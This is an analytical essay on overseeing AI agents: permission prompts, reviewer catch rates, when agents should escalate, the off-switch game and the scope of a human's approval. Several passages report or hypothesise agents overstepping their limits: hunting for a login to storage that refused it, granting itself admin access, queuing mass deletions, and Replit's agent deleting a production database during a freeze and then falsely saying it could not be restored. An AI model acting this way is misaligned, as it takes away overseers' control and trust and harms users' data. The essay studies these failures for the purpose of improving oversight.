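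The other study, *SHRIMP* (Schroder, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), used OpenAI's GPT 5.1 to plan kitchen tasks for a robot, such as setting a table. People could edit the plan and test it in a physical simulation before the robot moved. The 35 participants felt more in control and found the robot's behaviour more transparent than with a version that hid the plan. The simulation is promising because it lets people judge a plan by what it does. The firm could do something similar by letting the manager's agent practise the move on a copy of a few hundred records.

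Cocoa's users also felt more in control without clearly getting more useful results. Fewer corrections and a more pleasant tool still make the planning mode worthwhile, as long as the firm doesn't treat them as evidence that the plan is right.

Part of the difficulty is that real work often has no fixed correct answer. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three user studies on how people verify the work of an agent that operates a computer. The obstacles it describes include assumptions built into the agent's work and users who change their minds about what counts as correct. If the manager decides on Sunday that customers without a valid address don't matter after all, Friday's plan may become correct without anyone editing it.

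### Explanations and the freedom to adjust

An explanation might help people judge a plan without editing it. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners*, tested this with 30 people, using a puzzle in which a robot with two grippers moves balls between rooms. Some plans came from a conventional search program that was always right. Others came from OpenAI's GPT-4o, and the researchers arranged for half of those to be wrong.

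Participants correctly accepted or rejected 76% of the language model's plans without an explanation and 88% with one, but the explanations did not significantly change their trust in the planner. The plans' correctness affected trust much more. After learning how the plans had turned out, participants rated their trust in the search program at 6.27 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.85 for the language model.

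The improvement from 76% to 88% is less encouraging than it looks, because the explanations told participants whether each plan was correct before they judged it. A typical one read something like "this plan is wrong because the robot misses the steps of moving ball4". In the sessions without explanations, participants judged each plan before learning whether it was correct. It is surprising that 12% of judgements were still wrong when participants had been given the answer. The researchers also wrote the explanations themselves, whereas the manager at midnight would get hers from an agent that may not know its plan is wrong.

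Chen and colleagues also let participants choose a point from which the model would rewrite its plan. Their trust was slightly higher than with the basic planner, and they judged the plans slightly less accurately (69% correct), but neither difference was statistically significant. The researchers suggest that people may assume a revised plan has been corrected, although the same model wrote both versions.

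Older research suggests that the chance to make changes may affect acceptance. He and colleagues cite two papers by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey on algorithm aversion, people's tendency to avoid an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake. *Algorithm Aversion* (2015) described the tendency and argued that avoiding the algorithm is often an error. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018) found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify it, even slightly, which He and colleagues attribute to a sense of control.

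This can improve results. If an algorithm usually decides better than a person, a small adjustment that persuades the person to use it can help even if the adjustment makes the algorithm's decisions slightly worse. But the same sense of control could lead the manager to accept a bad plan. She might swap two harmless steps, feel that the plan was now partly hers, and let the agent run it without asking why it deletes the old table so early. So a firm that wants employees to adopt an agent has a reason to let them edit its plans, but it shouldn't treat their acceptance as a safety check.

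### What experienced users do

Participants in these studies had used their agent for less than an hour. People who use one every day might learn when to trust it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) reports that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

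Experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.) Anthropic interprets the two trends together as a shift from approving each action to watching and stepping in when necessary.

A rough calculation gives this some support. Someone who approves actions manually can stop the agent by refusing one, and users refuse about 3% of requests. If a turn contains three requests, they will refuse at least one in about 9% of manually approved turns (1 − 0.97³). If we count every session without full auto-approval as manual, new users would stop the agent in about 12% of turns (7% by refusing and 5% by interrupting), and experienced users in about 14% (5% by refusing and 9% by interrupting). With ten requests per turn, the totals would be 26% for new users and 25%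 for experienced users. The number of requests is a guess, and experienced users may refuse at a different rate, but their extra interruptions could plausibly make up for their fewer refusals.

However, people who stop the agent equally often may not be doing so for the right reasons. When Anthropic had a model sort 500,000 interruptions, the most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or corrections. Another 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Preventing a dangerous action was not among the common reasons listed. That may be because such actions are rare, but it makes the interruption rate a very poor measure of how often people catch them.

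The two groups of users may also differ in more than experience. The auto-approval figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the time Anthropic published the figures had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have been readier to delegate from the start. Anthropic acknowledges that they may also attempt harder tasks, which need more human input. It also acknowledges that the product's default setting pushed new users towards manual approval. Anthropic changed that default in August, so new users' habits may now be quite different.

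Some of Anthropic's other figures give less support to the idea that users actively supervise agents. Among its own employees, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. In software that other firms build on its models, 87% of actions on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% on complex ones. People may have needed to intervene less because the agent had improved, but they were also less involved in complex tasks, where mistakes are harder to spot. The Decoder, a technology news site, interpreted the same February study as showing that experienced users "don't intervene much more often".

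*Looks Fine to Me* (2026), which observed users more closely, gives another reason for caution. Participants worked with an agent on code with a planted defect. Many inspected the code, ran tests and sent further instructions, but this activity didn't show whether they had examined the assumption that mattered. One participant ran the available tests and assumed the solution was correct when the tests passed. Others produced output that exposed a defect but misread it. All of these people could have looked like active supervisors in Anthropic's data.

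Experience doesn't clearly improve judgement either. Practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) tended to supervise the agent less as their confidence in it grew, and only 30.8% of survey respondents reviewed its changes step by step. Less supervision is sensible if their confidence matches the agent's actual reliability. But in He and colleagues' study, people who reported more experience with automatic assistants had trust in the results that was slightly less well calibrated. The correlation was weak (−0.195) and doesn't show that experience caused the difference.

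Users' expertise in the subject may matter more than their familiarity with the agent. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and found that people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of those about how to do it. Sessions that ran into trouble still ended in verified success 15% of the time when the user seemed expert in the task, compared with 4% for novices. This fits the idea that people can delegate the details and still keep useful control. But a model judged users' expertise partly by whether they corrected the agent, so the measure already includes some of the behaviour that might explain their success.

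Measuring auto-approval and interruptions also misses much of what supervisors do. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes developers who, besides watching the agent live, set limits before work starts, plan jointly with it, or review the results afterwards. An experienced user who auto-approves everything inside a locked test environment may be more careful than a beginner who clicks "allow" 50 times. *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (2026) similarly argues that broad delegation with timely recovery may be better oversight than narrow delegation without real inspection.

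The evidence supports part of Anthropic's interpretation. Experienced users haven't stopped supervising altogether, and many have changed how they do it. We don't know whether the new way is safer. Most people miss dangerous commands at permission prompts, so users may lose little protection by giving up the prompts, but nobody has shown that the same people would catch those commands by watching. Researchers could test this directly by planting a dangerous step in sessions that run without approval and recording how often new and experienced users interrupt before it takes effect.

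### When interrupting comes too late

People can recover from an agent's mistake only if they can still undo the damage. In the February study, Anthropic also had a model classify nearly a million individual actions by agents that other firms had built, and estimated that 0.8% of them, or about 8,000, were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

The estimate is useful but rough. The model had access to the context of each action but not to the customer's whole system, so it often couldn't determine whether a deleted table had a backup. Some of the actions may also have been simulations. Because Anthropic sampled individual actions, long programming jobs with hundreds of small file edits count for more than short jobs. An agent that mostly answers customers' emails would take irreversible actions much more often.

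The percentage also gives all irreversible actions the same weight, whether the agent sends one badly worded email or deletes every customer record. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a study of 20 computer science students using a general-purpose agent, found that whether an action could be undone mattered more to the students than how much was at stake, but both matter to the firm.

If the database agent took 500 actions overnight and the 0.8% figure applied to it, about four would be irreversible. The manager could answer questions about those four without staying up all night.

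## When asking a person is worth the cost

Each of the four questions a night takes the manager's time and can hold up the copy for hours, and she may approve a harmful action anyway. A question is worth asking if the harm her answer is likely to prevent outweighs the time and delay.

### Building the rule

Suppose the agent wants to run a command that clears space on the full disk. Let *p* be the chance that the command is wrong, perhaps because it deletes files the firm needs, and *L* the loss if it is. Running such commands without asking costs the firm *p* × *L* on average. A perfect reviewer who answered at once would prevent all of that loss and would cost only her time, *c*. The agent should then ask when:

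```
p × L > c
```

With a 1% chance of losing $20,000, the expected loss is $200, so the firm could sensibly spend up to $200 of a perfect reviewer's time on the question. (The amounts in this example are invented.)

A real reviewer stops only a share of the harmful commands, the catch rate *q*, so asking prevents *p* × *q* × *L*. The work may also have to wait for her, at a delay cost *d*. And she may refuse a command that was fine. If she does this with probability *f*, and a good command is worth *G* to the firm, those refusals cost (1 − *p*) × *f* × *G* on average. The agent should now ask when:

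```
p × q × L > c + d + (1 − p) × f × G
```

Suppose five minutes of the manager's time costs $5. An eight-hour wait costs $8, because the firm has until Monday and loses little by finishing later. If she never refuses a good command, *f* is zero and asking costs $13. The table combines these values with the catch rates from Anthropic's study of 1,053 testers.

| Who answers | Harmful commands stopped | What asking is worth | Smallest loss that justifies $13 |
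|---|---|---|---|
| A perfect reviewer | 100% | $200 | $1,300 |
| A typical tester | 13.6% | $27 | $9,600 |
| A tester after 50 or more prompts | 5% | $10 | $26,000 |
| A person, after an automated check has allowed the command | 0.57% (6 of 1,053) | $1 | $228,000 |

The agent should ask a person if people's catch rate is 13.6%, but not if it is 5%, even though the command is equally dangerous in both cases. If an automated check goes first, a person's answer is worth only about $1, because people caught very few of the commands that the check let through. The check by itself would be worth $178 at its 89% catch rate, and it uses little computing.

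The $228,000 threshold is an estimate from only six commands, so sampling error alone means the true value could be anywhere from about $105,000 to $620,000. But even $105,000 is far above the $20,000 at stake here.

Setting *f* to zero also overstates the reviewer's accuracy. Claude Code's users refuse 3% of permission prompts. If the manager wrongly refused 3% of good commands, each worth $500, the refusals would cost $14.85 on average and bring the total cost to $27.85, slightly more than asking is worth at 13.6%. Some of the users' refusals were presumably right, so 3% is a pessimistic value for *f*.

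The cost of delay can change suddenly. Waiting until eight on Sunday morning costs $8, but waiting until Monday afternoon could cost thousands in lost orders. The agent could nearly eliminate the delay by calling the manager at midnight, but that would be a greater burden on the manager than five minutes of office time.

### Fewer questions, better answers

The catch rates in the table come from routine permission prompts. A firm that follows the rule would send its manager far fewer questions, and she would probably answer them better than the testers did. The testers did better early in a session, when they blocked about 17%. They saw the text of a command, whereas the manager could see a count of the records in both tables. Unlike her, they also had nothing to lose from a wrong answer.

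Whether to ask also depends on the type of question. For most of the harmful actions that an early version of Anthropic's check missed, the question was whether the user had consented, and the manager is the best person to answer that. She can answer "Did you mean me to delete this table before comparing the databases?" without reading any code.

If a rare and clear request raised her catch rate to 50%, asking about the disk command would be worth $100. The 50% is a guess, because nobody has measured that rate. Even at the testers' early rate of 17%, asking would be worth only $34.

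If more questions make her read each one less carefully, every trivial question has a hidden cost. Suppose five commands a day each carry an expected loss of $200, and 50 harmless prompts lower her catch rate on those five from 17% to 5%. The firm then loses an extra 5 × 0.12 × $200, or $120 a day, which adds $2.40 to the cost of each harmless prompt. The real effect may be smaller, because Anthropic's figures don't prove that the earlier prompts caused the drop.

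### Acting, asking or doing nothing

The rule compares asking with acting, but the agent could also choose not to run the command. Suppose the command could cause a loss of $100,000, a good command is worth $500, and the other values stay the same. The table shows the average value of each choice.

| Choice | Average result |
|---|---|
| Run the command | −$505 |
| Ask a reviewer who catches 13.6% | −$382 |
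| Do nothing | $0 |
| Ask a perfect reviewer | $482 |

Under the rule, the agent asks the ordinary reviewer because asking is better than acting without approval, but doing nothing is better still. The reviewer would have to catch at least 52% of the harmful commands for asking her to be better than doing nothing. With a weak reviewer, an approval step can therefore lead a firm to run commands that it should have ruled out.

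In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Horvitz worked out a general version of this three-way choice. He described LookOut, a Microsoft program that read a user's incoming email and could open the calendar and fill in an appointment. LookOut used the text of each message to estimate the probability that the user wanted this help. It then opened the calendar, asked the user, or did nothing, depending on which had the highest expected utility (the average value of an option's outcomes, weighted by their probabilities).

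Horvitz rated each outcome from zero to one. With invented ratings, the choice might look like this:

| LookOut's choice | User wants an appointment | User doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Open the calendar | 1 | 0 |
| Ask | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Do nothing | 0.4 | 1 |

If the probability is *x*, opening the calendar is worth *x*, asking is worth 0.8 + 0.1*x*, and doing nothing is worth 1 − 0.6*x*. LookOut should do nothing when *x* is below 29%, ask when it is between 29% and 89%, and open the calendar when it is above 89%. If the user is busy, and being interrupted lowers the value of asking by another 0.2 whatever she answers, LookOut should ask only when *x* is between 57% and 67%, do nothing below that range, and open the calendar above it.

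Users could set the ratings or the two thresholds themselves. LookOut also learned how long people read a message before they wanted the calendar, and waited that long before offering it. If it couldn't identify the day of a meeting, it showed the likely week and left the rest to the user. Horvitz preferred a system that did less but got it right to one that made a precise guess someone would have to undo. The database agent could likewise move a few large files to another disk instead of deleting them.

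*SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) gives current agents a similar three-way choice between executing the action, asking, and refusing. Refusal matters more for them than it did for LookOut, whose user knew whether she wanted an appointment and could close an unwanted calendar window in a second. The manager may not know whether a disk command is safe, so asking her can cause a delay and still produce the wrong answer.

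### Why an uncertain agent should defer

The rule so far is for the firm, which decides when its agent must ask. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines, from the agent's side, when a machine that pursues a person's interests has a reason to let that person stop it.

In the off-switch game, a robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the person either allows the action or switches the robot off. Switching it off is worth zero to her. The robot's goal is to do what is best for the person, but it is unsure how much she would value the action. A rational person allows the action if it is good for her and stops it if it is bad, so her decision gives the robot information it lacked.

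Suppose skipping the damaged customer records gains the manager $1,000 if she doesn't need those customers on Monday and costs her $1,000 if she does. The agent assigns some probability to her not needing them.

| Agent's belief that skipping is right | Act at once | Wait, and she is always right | Wait, and she is wrong 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | $200 | $600 | $500 |
| 95% | $900 | $950 | $850 |
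| 100% | $1,000 | $1,000 | $900 |

Suppose an action gains $1,000 if it goes well and loses $1,000 if it does harm. An agent that is 60% sure the action will go well gains $400 on average by waiting for a manager who is always right, because she stops the action in the 40% of cases where it would do harm. The gain falls to $50 if the agent is 95% sure, and to zero if it is 100% sure. If the manager is wrong 10% of the time, the agent that is 60% sure should still wait, but the agent that is 95% sure can expect to do better without her. When the possible gain and loss are equal, waiting helps only if the manager makes mistakes less often than the agent would.

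Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derived a formula for the case where the robot's belief about the action's value follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ²:

```
gain from waiting = σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × P(correction)
```

Here π is the probability that the person allows the action, and E[π′] measures how much more readily she allows it as its value rises. P(correction) is the chance that she overrules the robot's best guess. The variance makes waiting more attractive only if her choice responds to the action's value. The subtracted term is what the robot would expect to lose if she overruled it at random.

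In the paper's example of human error, a self-driving car takes an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. Giving the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible because the car is better able than the toddler to determine what it should do.

Their more generous model of an imperfect adult assumes that people make mistakes mainly when little is at stake. With a moderate amount of error, a person would allow an action that costs her $1,000 about 12% of the time, but one that costs her $5,000 only about once in 22,000 times. Anthropic's testers approved 86% of the clearly dangerous commands. They had nothing at stake, so this doesn't disprove the model, but inattention can produce errors that don't become rarer as the danger grows.

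Later work relaxed some of the assumptions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) covers any pattern of belief and human error, and reduces the robot's choice to five statistics. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) concludes that if the person is only partly rational, a robot has a reason to keep its off switch only if it is uncertain about her preferences. This is because a fully certain agent loses by waiting for someone who sometimes errs, as the $900 in the bottom row of the table shows.

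A developer can't solve this by making the agent doubt everything. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot that was more uncertain than the evidence justified produced less value, and the loss grew when it had more actions to choose from. Their game also leaves out the cost of waiting. If asking costs $13, an agent that is nearly certain has a reason to skip the question even when the manager is always right.

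An agent is most likely to skip asking a person when its confidence is high, and that confidence may be unjustified. A firm therefore can't rely on the agent's own calculation to make it wait. An approval gate outside the model makes the agent wait regardless of its confidence.

### How well agents judge when to ask

A gate covers only the actions somebody listed in advance. For everything else, the agent decides whether to hand the choice to a person (escalation), and that decision depends on its estimate of *p*. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) tested how well eight language models make this decision in *Act or Escalate?*.

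The simplest form of the rule assumes a reviewer who is always right. If an escalation costs *c* and a mistake costs *L*, the agent should escalate when its chance of being correct is below 1 − *c*/*L*. When a mistake costs four times as much as an escalation, that threshold is 75%.

The models predicted recorded human decisions, such as whether a lender approved a loan or whether a guest kept a hotel booking. Each prompt included the accuracy of a simple statistical rule for similar cases. The model made its prediction, then chose whether to act on it or escalate. The researchers used how often each model escalated at different accuracies to estimate the accuracy at which it would escalate half the time.

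This implicit threshold was 53% for OpenAI's GPT-5-mini and 91% for the smaller GPT-5-nano. GPT-5-mini acted as if a mistake were about twice as bad as an escalation, and GPT-5-nano as if it were 11 times as bad. For two other models the estimate exceeded 100%, meaning the fitted line predicted that they would escalate more than half the time even at perfect accuracy. The prompts didn't say how bad a mistake or an escalation was, so none of these thresholds was wrong in itself. But a firm that replaced one model with another could change how often its agent asks without changing the agent's instructions.

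Most models also overestimated their own accuracy. They were overconfident in 66% of the 304 combinations of model and type of case. An accurate average can hide large errors on particular types of case. GPT-5-mini estimated its accuracy at 80% on average, close to the actual 78%, but its estimates were 38 percentage points too low for one group of loan cases and 27 points too high for one group of online comments.

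DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then told two of the models that a mistake cost four times as much as an escalation, and checked how often they chose the cheaper option:

| Model | Ordinary prompt | Told the costs | More reasoning | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 62.0% | 63.9% | 61.9% | 78.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 64.7% | 75.8% | 73.2% | 87.1% |

This is encouraging for a firm that can put a price on its mistakes, since it only has to state the price and let the model reason. Training on worked examples of the calculation helped even more. The Qwen model then chose correctly almost every time, including on a type of task it had not been trained on.

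However, the prompt gave that model the accuracy figure, *p*, that it needed. When the researchers removed this figure, the model made one up, usually between 75% and 85%. Training had taught it to use *p* but not to estimate it, so it still did the arithmetic correctly but made the right choice only 48% to 68% of the time at the four-to-one cost ratio.

*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion for a small model that can hand its work to a larger one. The helper can also be wrong, so the small model should hand over when its own chance of success is below the helper's chance minus the cost of the handover divided by *L*, the cost of a mistake. If the helper is right 90% of the time and a handover costs a tenth as much as a mistake, the threshold is 80%. Shaikh shows mathematically that better probability estimates matter more than a cleverer rule, and identifies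 confident mistakes as the main danger, since a confidently wrong agent doesn't ask for help, however good its helper is.

These are single decisions, whereas an agent moving a database finds out what it doesn't know as it works. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, by Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) at the AI data company Scale AI, comes closer to that situation. The team took 300 programming and database tasks and hid or garbled three to five pieces of necessary information in each. One task, for example, was to count "quick pit stops," with no definition of quick. The agents had three attempts at each task and could question a simulated person, who answered only questions about a missing item.

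The results for the 150 database tasks were:

| Model | Solved with full information | Solved when it had to ask | Missing items it asked about | Questions that were relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% |

On the programming tasks, no model solved even 10% when it had to ask.

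The fall in solved tasks partly reflects the scoring, because an agent had to resolve every missing item to pass. If an agent has a 61% chance of noticing each gap, independently of the others, it will notice all four gaps in a task in about 14% of attempts. Given three attempts, it will do so at least once about 36% of the time, which is close to Claude's 39.3%. The share of missing items noticed is therefore a better measure of judgement than the share of tasks solved, though Claude's result is still poor. Nearly half of Claude's questions on the database tasks were also irrelevant, which would add to the manager's workload.

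Asking every question at the start wouldn't work either. When Claude could read the task description but couldn't explore the database, it asked about only 11% of the missing items. The manager's agent won't discover some of its questions until Saturday night, so she can't expect it to ask them on Friday.

Agents can get better at asking questions. Trinh and colleagues trained a smaller model by rewarding relevant questions, and it asked better questions and solved more tasks, including in a field it had not trained on. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, instead had the agent estimate how much an answer would improve its decision, then subtract the effort for the user. In tests that included flight booking and medical diagnosis, this method matched or beat the best hand-tuned confidence thresholds. Its lead reached 1.36 points on the researchers' utility scale when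 questions required a lot of effort from the user.

### What the reviewer's time costs

*Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, a Business Times opinion piece by a technology executive at the database company MongoDB, cites a McKinsey finding that human oversight made up 70% to 75% of the variable running costs of a bank's AI customer-service agent.

The original, McKinsey's *Where AI agents pay off* (2026), gives the same range and puts the cost of running the model at 20% to 25%. Both are shares of variable costs, which rise with each task, so they leave out fixed costs such as cloud infrastructure and the staff who maintain the agent. McKinsey, which sells advice on the subject, bases the article on its own analysis and work with clients, but doesn't say how many banks it covered or how it measured oversight.

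A high share of total cost doesn't show that oversight is excessive. If model prices halved and nothing else changed, oversight's share would rise from 75% to about 86%, even though people were reviewing no more than before. The whole process may also still be cheap. In McKinsey's illustration, agents cut the cost of opening a bank account from $50–$150 per customer to $10–$30, with two to four teams of people still providing oversight.

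The price of one review would be more useful, and McKinsey's other figures allow a rough guess. In one example, doubling new customers from 2,500 to 5,000 a year raised an agent's cost by about $5,000, or $2 per extra customer. If oversight was 70% to 75% of that, and people reviewed 10% to 20% of cases, as McKinsey would expect for this kind of work, one review cost between $7 and $15. This estimate combines figures from different examples, so it could easily be wrong by a factor of two or more, but it suggests that the $13 in the database example isn't absurd.

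A question that takes five minutes to answer may take up far more of a reviewer's time if it interrupts concentrated work, because she also has to get back to what she was doing. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) cites research which found that the timing of interruptions affects how well people complete a task, and that people need time to recover from badly timed ones.

Anthropic reports that users in business accounts who adopted its automated check produced about 25% more sets of code changes than those who didn't. This gives some idea of how much permission prompts slow work, but the figure comes from the company that sells the check, and the most productive teams may have been the first to adopt it.

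### Waiting in line for the manager

The delay cost depends on how many other agents need the same person. Suppose questions reach the manager at random moments and she takes five minutes on average to answer one. The simplest model in queueing theory, which assumes that her answering times also vary randomly, gives the average wait before she starts on a question:

```
average wait = 5 minutes × u / (1 − u)
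```

Here *u* is the share of her time that the questions take up.

| Questions per hour | Share of her time | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 50% | 5 minutes |
| 9.6 | 80% | 20 minutes |
| 10.8 | 90% | 45 minutes |
| 11.4 | 95% | 1 hour 35 minutes |
| 11.88 | 99% | 8 hours 15 minutes |

The wait for an answer grows sharply as the person answering gets busier, because questions arrive unevenly. Someone who is busy 50% of the time can catch up after a burst of questions. Someone who is busy 95% of the time has only three spare minutes an hour, so a handful of questions that arrive together can delay answers for the rest of the morning.

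If each agent asks a question every two hours, each waits 55 minutes on average with 22 agents and almost two hours with 23. With 24, the queue would grow without limit. In practice, agents that stop while they wait would ask fewer questions, but that would keep the queue short only because work had stopped. The firm should therefore plan for a reviewer to have plenty of unused time. A manager who is busy 80% of the day cannot take on a quarter more questions without long delays.

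When several agents share one person, each question also delays the others. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026; not the team that built PreFlect) models this situation and penalizes interruption, answering and delay separately. The person is available in each period with probability *a*, so an agent that needs an answer waits 1/*a* periods on average. If two agents are stuck, the one answered second waits another 1/*a* periods on average. If the person is available half the time, that is two extra periods, so she should answer the agent with the more urgent task first.

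After asking a question, an agent can keep searching old records and withdraw the question if it finds the answer. It can also do work that doesn't depend on the answer. This may be a reason to ask sooner, because the agent loses little time by waiting, while searching would delay its other work. An agent with nothing else to do should sometimes search first. Since the choice depends partly on what other work the agent has, the number of questions it asks is a poor measure of how well it works.

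The best order for answering agents' questions depends on the whole queue. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, task A is urgent, but its agent has a 75% chance of finding the answer itself. Task B is less urgent, and its agent has only a 10% chance. If these are the only two tasks, the person should answer A first. But if a third task arrives that only she can resolve, she should answer B first and let A's agent search, because it will probably find the answer without her. Ranking tasks by urgency alone would wrongly put A ahead of B in this second case.

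The researchers' method estimates how much the tasks in each pair delay each other. In 864 simulated cases, its average cost was 18% to 31% lower than that of three standard rules for when to ask. The simulations assumed that the person's answers were always right and that the system knew each search's chance of success. The method also had the lowest average cost in a smaller test with real language-model agents. The exact saving probably won't carry over to the database firm, but the queue will be a problem for any firm whose agents share a manager.

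### Where the calculation breaks down

The firm usually doesn't know *p*. If the chance that the disk command is wrong could be anything from 0.1% to 10%, asking a reviewer with a 13.6% catch rate is worth anything from $3 to $272. The firm can instead work out how high *p* must be to justify asking. With a loss of $20,000 and a cost of $13, asking that reviewer is worthwhile if *p* is above about 0.5%. The manager may be able to say whether more than one command in 200 goes wrong, even if she couldn't give a precise figure.

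But experience can't easily show that *p* is low enough. After *n* similar commands without an error, the firm can be 95% confident only that the error rate is below about 3/*n*. To rule out an error rate of 0.5%, it would need about 600 error-free commands that resemble the next one, but an agent that improvises is often doing something it has never done on that system. The record is even less useful against an attacker, who can choose the moment when the agent is most likely to go wrong.

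The calculation also treats a 1% chance of losing $20,000 and a 1-in-100,000 chance of losing $20 million as equal, because both average $200. The firm would recover from the smaller loss but might not survive the larger one, and an average over many weekends doesn't apply if the firm closes after the first. Asking a person isn't enough protection against the larger loss, because a reviewer who catches 13.6% of harmful commands leaves more than 86% of the risk in place.

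It is often better to reduce the loss, *L*, before asking anyone. If a $5 backup stored separately would cut the loss from $20,000 to $200, the expected loss falls from $200 to $2, and the agent can run the command without waking the manager. PocketOS lacked this protection because it kept its backups with the live data. If the firm can't reduce a ruinous loss, it can remove the agent's permission to run the command.

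The last problem is whose losses to count in *L*. Suppose the firm would bear $2,000 of the $20,000 loss and its customers the rest. A question to the typical reviewer is worth $27 when everyone's loss is counted, so the agent should ask, but a firm that counts only its own share values the question at less than $3 and doesn't ask. This can happen without bad faith, because the firm's accounts include its own costs but not most of its customers' costs.

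Even a total of everyone's gains and losses may not show who is at risk. If skipping the damaged records saves the firm a weekend's work but leaves one customer without a service she depends on, the firm may save more in dollars than she loses. But she gets none of the savings and never agreed to take the risk.

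## When a new plan goes beyond what was approved

The manager accepted a certain level of risk to the firm and its customers when she approved the six steps on Friday. If the agent changes the plan at midnight, her approval may no longer cover what it does. But if it asks her about every change, the long waits and careless answers will return. The firm therefore needs a way to tell which changes her approval still covers.

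### What the manager approved

An approval covers a goal, a method and an authorised scope. Here the goal is to have every customer record in the new database by Monday. The method is the steps and the tools used to carry them out, and the scope is what the agent may access or change. The manager probably saw only the method in writing, since that is what a plan lists. She took the goal for granted and may never have thought about the scope.

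A new plan can change any of the three:

| Kind of replan | Midnight example | Goal | Method | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retry | Run the same copy again | Same | Same | Same |
| New method within scope | Use another copying tool on the same server | Same | Different | Same |
| Method that needs wider scope | Copy to another department's storage | Same | Different | Wider |
| Changed goal | Finish without the damaged records | Different | Same or different | Same or wider |

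Her approval covers a retry only if repeating the step does no harm, such as copying the same customers twice.

Deleting the old table at midnight is harder to classify, because the manager had approved the deletion, but only as the last step. The scope of an approval therefore has to include conditions as well as a list of systems. Deleting the table early exceeds that scope, even though the agent needs no new password to do it.

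Skipping the damaged records has the opposite problem. The agent reads the old database and writes to the new one, exactly as the manager allowed, but the result isn't what she asked for.

### How an agent leaves its scope without noticing

Suppose the agent decides that the full disk is the problem and looks for more space:

1. It deletes temporary files that its own copying tool left behind.
2. It compresses its own logs, which frees very little.
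3. It finds that the server can also reach the finance department's storage, and tries to write there.
4. The storage refuses, so the agent looks for a login that will open it.

At every step, the agent is looking for more space. It was within its scope when it cleaned up its own files and outside it when it turned to the finance department's storage, but the goal doesn't specify that boundary. The final comparison will pass no matter where the extra space came from. The replanning loop outlined earlier has the same gap, because it checks whether another route exists but not whether anyone has permitted it.

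"Disk full" and "access denied" both reach the agent as a failed step. A full disk is a technical limit, but a refusal may reflect somebody's decision to keep the agent out. An agent that treats both as problems to solve will try to get around that decision too. Some refusals are mistakes, such as an expired password, but the person who controls the storage should decide which ones are.

An agent is more likely to go beyond what was approved if it keeps trying after failures. Suppose it can think of ten ways to find space, of which the manager would permit eight, and it tries them in random order. The chance that its first attempt is prohibited is 20%. If six permitted attempts have failed, two of the remaining four ways are prohibited, so the chance rises to 50%. If all eight permitted ways fail, only prohibited ones are left. An agent with no preference for breaking rules can therefore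 still break them if the task is hard and it has no reason to stop.

### Three actions that a check stopped

Anthropic describes three actions that the automated check in Claude Code stopped when its own staff were using the agent.

In one case, the agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. Anyone on the internet could then have read it, not just people inside the company. The check blocked the publication and prompted the user to decide what to do next.

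In another case, a user asked the agent to set up read-only access to billing, and the agent chose a role with full administrative control over the cloud account. A test of whether the new role could read the bills would presumably have passed, because an administrator can read them too. Testing only whether the agent met its goal therefore won't reveal whether it took more access than it needed.

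The third action came during a long session, when the agent tried to stop processes across about 2,000 pods, which are small groups of programs that a computing cluster runs as units. It had also queued deletions that would have shut down hundreds of processors during AI training jobs. Anthropic doesn't say what the user had asked for. The agent may have misread its task, or it may have found a drastic solution to a much smaller problem.

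Anthropic says that in each case the agent then found a safer route or asked the user. It picked these examples for an announcement promoting the check and doesn't say how many similar actions got through. I think the examples illustrate well how agents exceed their scope, but they are weak evidence of how reliably the check stops them.

### Two cases that nobody stopped

Replit's agent deleted Jason Lemkin's production database in July 2025. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) reports that he had told the agent not to change any code without permission. According to SFist (2025), his directives included "always show all proposed changes before implementing". By Lemkin's account, the agent was allowed only to propose changes during the freeze.

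Fortune reports that the agent later wrote that it had panicked over empty query results, but an explanation that a language model writes afterwards is poor evidence of what caused the deletion. The agent also told Lemkin that he couldn't roll the database back. He recovered the data anyway, and The Stack points out that Replit's documentation already described a rollback that included database changes. A user who believed the agent might have given up on recoverable data.

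Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced a planning-only mode and automatic separation of development and production databases. The separation protects production data even when the agent ignores its instructions, provided the agent has no other way to access the production database.

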